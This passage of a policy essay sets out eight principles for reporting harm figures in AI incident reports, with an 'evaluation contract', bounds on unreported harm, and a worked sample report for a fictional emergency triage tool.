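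The most direct request for usage data comes from the insurance industry, which needs it to set prices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends basing premiums on how much a customer uses AI, as well as on its revenue or number of staff. It suggests that insurers work with model suppliers to track that use, much as some car insurers track mileage. It also calls for a shared incident database drawn from public records and policyholders' private data. An insurer with both usage and incident data would have a numerator and a denominator for the same customers, though outsiders might see neither.

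## Principles for harm figures in AI incident reports

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) contains the most useful existing template for an incident report. The template has fields for how many users and how many non-users an incident affected, and for whether each number is known, estimated or unknown, but no field for how many people used the system without harm. A regulator with a thousand completed forms could add up the people affected but couldn't work out anybody's risk. Reports that follow the eight principles below would include the missing figures. Some of the principles come from published work, and others are proposals based on what went wrong with earlier harm figures.

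### The evaluation contract

California collected disengagement reports to keep track of companies testing automated vehicles, but readers used them to rank the companies. Lin and colleagues (September 2026) propose an "evaluation contract" to prevent this kind of misuse. It is a written specification, not a legal agreement, of the assumptions behind a comparison that uses data from a deployed system. It has five parts, shown here for a company that says its chatbot is safer for people in crisis than last year's version.

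- **Construct:** the evaluator defines the capability and checks that the measured outcome represents it. (Does a bad reply in a test stand for harm to a person?)
- **Exposure:** the evaluator specifies the opportunities for the outcome to occur. (All conversations, or only those with people in crisis?)
- **Domain:** the evaluator states which users and conditions the claim covers. (Does it hold for teenagers, or in Spanish?)
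- **Capture:** the evaluator documents how staff or software found and classified the events. (Did the company search as hard last year?)
- **Governance:** the evaluator states who had access to the data, how they built the comparison and how independent they were. (Did the company mark its own chatbot's replies?)

The contract is still only a concept. Lin and colleagues developed it from automated driving and say that using it elsewhere needs more research. It is also designed for comparing systems, so it doesn't require the total number of people harmed, which an incident report should include.

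### Eight principles

**1. Writers should state the question before choosing the unit.** Lin and colleagues recommend deciding first what claim or decision the figure has to support. Otherwise, writers may divide harms by whatever data operators already collect for other purposes. An officer deciding whether to approve one more strike needs a different rate from a resident living under the bombing. A report could open by stating its question in one sentence, using the four-part format of Mengesha and colleagues, and a writer who can't complete that sentence isn't ready to publish a rate.

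**2. Publish the numerator, the denominator and the total harm together.** The numerator isn't always the number of people harmed. The coalition's figure of one in 157, for example, counted strikes, not deaths. Mengesha and colleagues warn that their own categories don't measure the scale of harm and that people should read them alongside the underlying estimates. Publishing all three also lets readers who dislike the chosen rate calculate another.

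**3. Give one rate per use and one per person exposed.** The main reason is the catheter paradox, in which hospitals looked worse on the rate per use although fewer patients fell ill. An operator can also lower a rate per use by adding harmless uses, which is harder to do with a rate per person. A rate per person also accounts for repeated exposure. Fakih and colleagues proposed a similar pair of rates for catheters, and extending it to AI is a new proposal. "Exposed" should cover anyone the system could harm, including pedestrians near a robotaxi. If those people can't be counted individually, the report should use the resident population and say so.

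**4. Harm figures should count every person harmed, including bystanders, as well as every event.** *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, gives a malware campaign one record however many victims it had. Lavender's accuracy figure left out the neighbours killed alongside a target. The template by Sidhu and colleagues has separate fields for users and non-users, and they find that the European Commission's template focuses narrowly on users. Sidhu and colleagues leave open how to count one model's failure when it affects many people or many deployments. A workable rule would be to count each person once per reporting period and report events separately.

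**5. The report should state how much the volume of use changed.** In Somalia, most of the extra civilian deaths after Maven arrived came from the increase in strikes. The report should give the changes in use and harm as multiples, such as "use × 2.4, deaths × 3.2". It should also state whether the way uses are counted changed, because software that starts counting every screen refresh as a use will appear to have become much safer.

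**6. The report should name the baseline.** Lavender's defenders said that tired analysts would have made more mistakes, but nobody has published an error rate for analysts doing the same job. The report should state who or what did the work before, where and when, and whether investigators used the same definition of harm and searched equally hard in both periods. If there is no baseline, the report should list it as "none" so that readers don't assume one that favors the system.

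**7. Reports should state how the harms were found and whether the count is a minimum.** Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 per cent of incidents. A company that relied only on its monitors would have missed many of these. Slow harms are the hardest to find. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependency on a system or subtle persuasion rarely produces a single event that anyone can report. A report should list where investigators looked and replace "no harms" with "none found", followed by the method. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* likewise describes a category with no recorded incidents as "absence of evidence".

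**8. Log which decisions used AI, fix definitions in advance, and break rates down by group.** The American military couldn't say whether AI had helped to choose the target in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Lin and colleagues argue that operators should design their records before deployment, because they may not be able to recover the information later. According to *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026), most classifications of AI incidents don't record how much the system could do without a person's approval. A log should therefore show whether the software advised, acted with approval or acted alone. Definitions need a date, so that nobody can redefine "harm" after seeing the results. Santoro calls for separate rates by group.

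| Principle | Part of the contract | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question first | Construct | Lin and colleagues; Mengesha and colleagues |
| 2. Numerator, denominator and total | Exposure (the total has no place in it) | Partly Mengesha and colleagues; the full set is proposed |
| 3. Per use and per person | Exposure | Proposed, adapting Fakih and colleagues |
| 4. People and events | Construct | Sidhu and colleagues; the counting rule is proposed |
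| 5. Change in use | Exposure | Mengesha and colleagues |
| 6. Baseline | Governance | Lin and colleagues; the RAVE checklist |
| 7. How harms came to light | Capture | Lin and colleagues; Sidhu and colleagues |
| 8. Logs, definitions and groups | Capture and domain | Lin and colleagues; Santoro; Srivastava and Sah |

None of the eight principles requires the evaluator to be independent, although the governance part of the contract also covers independence. An operator could follow all eight and still be the only party able to check the figures.

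### Bounds on unreported harm

When some harms go unreported, a single rate looks more precise than it is. Srivastava and Sah recommend bounds of the kind developed by the economist Charles Manski, which give the lowest and highest values consistent with the data. These bounds widen as the share of missing cases grows.

Suppose a clinic uses an AI tool on 1,000 patients and later traces 900 of them, 18 of whom were harmed. Anywhere from none to all of the other 100 may also have been harmed, so the true number is between 18 and 118, or 1.8 to 11.8 per cent. The range is 10 percentage points wide because the clinic couldn't trace 10 per cent of the patients, and calculating it requires no assumptions about the untraced patients.

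Tracing even some of the missing patients narrows the range considerably. If the clinic picks 50 of the missing 100 at random, finds them and learns that two came to harm, the total is probably between 20 and 29, or 2.0 to 2.9 per cent. This is a much better use of a small budget than checking the 900 traced patients again.

Total harm is harder to bound from incident databases, because nobody has a list of the people missing from them. The recorded count is a lower bound if every record is genuine, but an upper bound requires an assumption about the share of harms recorded. Dividing the count by that share gives the true number, as with undercounted war deaths.

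If a database holds 40 harms and analysts think it captures between 20 and 80 per cent of them, the true number is between 50 and 200. The share captured depends on how many harms get through the six steps that Mengesha and colleagues describe. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and disclose it, and then the report has to be picked up by the database and judged relevant. If four in five harms got through each step, only 26 per cent would reach the database, and the true number would be about 150.

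The range will sometimes be too wide to be useful. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate when the plausible values span more than a factor of 100, which seems a sensible limit for incident reports too.

Comparing harm between groups requires only the make-up of the user population, not its size. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's share of reports with its share of users. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of users and files 17.5 per cent of reports, a ratio of 1.75. If its members file at most 25 per cent more reports per harm than average, their true risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4 times the average. The method's weakness is that the 25 per cent limit has to come from evidence outside the reports.

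### A sample report

The report below is about a fictional tool that helps nurses in 40 hospitals decide how urgently emergency patients need treatment. The tool rates each patient on arrival and again after the first tests, and a nurse accepts or changes each rating.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Among visits to the 40 emergency departments, how many people a year die or suffer lasting injury because a wrong urgency rating delayed their treatment? |
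| Definition of harm | As in the question, whether the nurse or the tool was wrong; fixed before launch |
| People harmed | 160 (a minimum) |
| Patients rated too low | 130: in 96 cases the nurse accepted the tool's rating, and in 34 the nurse lowered a correct one |
| Bystanders | 30 patients with correct ratings, who waited behind others rated too urgent |
| Events | 149, including one software failure that harmed 12 people |
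| Use | 3.2 million ratings, 1.6 million visits, 1 million people |
| Baseline | The same hospitals a year earlier, with nurses working alone: 150 people harmed in 1.25 million visits by 900,000 people |
| Change | Visits × 1.28, people harmed × 1.07 |
| How harms were found | Doctors reviewed the records of every patient who died or entered intensive care within a week, plus all complaints, in both years |
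| Share of harms found | 60 to 90 per cent (estimated from a random sample of other records) |

The hospitals can calculate three rates from these entries.

| Harmed per 100,000 | Year before | With the tool | Claim the rate supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | – | 5.0 | How often one use of the tool is followed by harm, for comparison with its next version |
| Visits | 12.0 | 10.0 | A visit may have become safer |
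| People | 16.7 | 16.0 | A patient's risk over the year hardly changed |

The developer would probably like to advertise the 17 per cent fall in harm per visit. Harm per person fell by only 4 per cent, because the average patient came 1.6 times instead of 1.4. The total number of people harmed rose by ten. At the old rate per visit, 1.6 million visits would have harmed 192 people, so the tool may have spared 32, but only if those visits would have happened without it. If shorter queues attracted people who would otherwise have seen a family doctor, the tool spared fewer than 32.

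The report should state several caveats. The fall per visit could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent interval runs from a 33 per cent fall to a 4 per cent rise. Between about 178 and 267 people were harmed while the tool was in use, allowing for harms that the reviewers missed. The comparison with the year before also depends on the reviewers finding about the same share of harms in both years. If they had found 84 per cent before and 70 per cent afterwards, the two rates per visit would be equal.

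The breakdown by group is more worrying. In the year before, patients who needed an interpreter and those who didn't both had 12 harms per 100,000 visits. With the tool, the rate fell to 8.9 for patients who didn't need an interpreter (124 people in 1.4 million visits) and rose to 18 for those who did (36 in 200,000). The rise could be chance, because only 18 patients in that group were harmed the year before, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups. A hospital with many patients who need interpreters should find out why the rates differ before relying on the average.

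None of the three rates shows how many of the 160 people the tool harmed. Nurses lowered correct ratings for 34 of them, which is evidence about how people use the tool, and some of the others might have received the same wrong rating from a nurse working alone.

### Objections

Companies will choose units that make their harm rates look low, as some already do. Requiring them to publish the total number of harms, the number of uses and the number of people exposed removes much of the benefit, because anyone can recalculate the rate. But the company would still define the harm and decide how hard to look for it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues for pooling reports collected directly from individuals, which would give outsiders a harm count that the company doesn't control. That works badly for the triage tool, since few patients know that software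 rated them. Lin and colleagues would keep operators involved, because operators have the best data, but would add external audits and independent replication. Those checks are weak unless a regulator has the power and money to send auditors in.

A second objection is that usage data are commercial or military secrets. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, which weakens the commercial objection. A company that won't do the same could publish a range or an index. If use rose by a factor of 1.8 and harms by a factor of 1.5, readers can work out that the harm rate fell by 17 per cent without knowing the number of users. A company could also publish the make-up of its users without the total, which is enough for Dai and colleagues' method.

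Militaries often publish the denominator already, as Israel and the United States did during the war in Iran. They withhold mainly the number of civilians harmed and the record of which strikes used AI. A commander can reasonably argue that current details of AI use would help an enemy, but that argument is much weaker for yearly totals published after a delay. A government can still refuse to publish those totals, because no outside regulator can force a military to do so. Privacy is a separate difficulty, since Sidhu and colleagues warn that people can sometimes be identified even from anonymised logs.

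Companies also keep data secret for internal reasons. The founder of the AI Incident Database writes that efforts to gather safety data are probably stuck unless companies' legal and engineering departments work together more closely. If so, adding a field to a form won't be enough, because the engineers who could fill it in may need permission from lawyers who worry that any number could be used in a lawsuit.

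Cost is a fair concern for small firms. Sidhu and colleagues want monitoring to be proportionate to risk, and would let a first report contain rough estimates, with details to follow. *EU AI Act implementation*, from the European research project ALFIE, notes that the EU's 2026 amendments already simplify smaller organisations' obligations. A small firm could start with the number of people harmed, the number exposed and the number of uses, each marked as known or estimated. The EU has some time to add these fields to its templates, since the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) says the Act will take full effect in 2028.

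A small firm's harm rate may be nearly useless by itself. If the firm finds no harms in 3,000 uses, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Several firms would have to pool their data in the same units to get a useful estimate. A rule that exempted small firms would also miss a ten-person company that sells dosing software to hospitals.

Different kinds of harm are hard to combine in a single figure. Srivastava and Sah multiply the chance of a failure by the chance that it becomes a harm and by the average severity. In their illustration, a lender makes 1,000 credit decisions a month, 3 per cent involve a failure, and 85 per cent of failures go through unchecked. At $50,000 per harm, the expected loss is $1.275 million a month. If human reviewers let only 15 per cent of failures through, it falls to $225,000 a month. This works because every harm is measured in dollars, and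 they acknowledge that combining financial losses, injuries to patients and power cuts would require a common scale.

An incident report should give separate rates for deaths, serious injuries and other harms, and should not add them together. But if one triage tool causes two deaths and 90 injuries a year and another causes five deaths and 30 injuries, separate rates don't settle which one a hospital should buy. The hospital has to decide how many injuries are as bad as a death, and it should do so openly.

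The last objection, that a low rate can't excuse a wrongful death, is correct, and a report shouldn't use a harm rate as a defence. If the triage tool gave a man with a heart attack a low urgency rating because of a fault the developer knew about, the safe outcomes of other visits don't reduce what the developer owes his family. A rate can even strengthen the family's case by showing that the developer should have expected such deaths.

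A regulator deciding whether to withdraw a medical AI tool also has to consider the people who would be harmed without it, so the harm rate matters a great deal. In practice, it is hard to keep this use of the rate separate from its use in lawsuits. A company that publishes a low rate will quote it in court and to journalists, and a jury may give it weight even when the only question is whether the company was careless with one patient.
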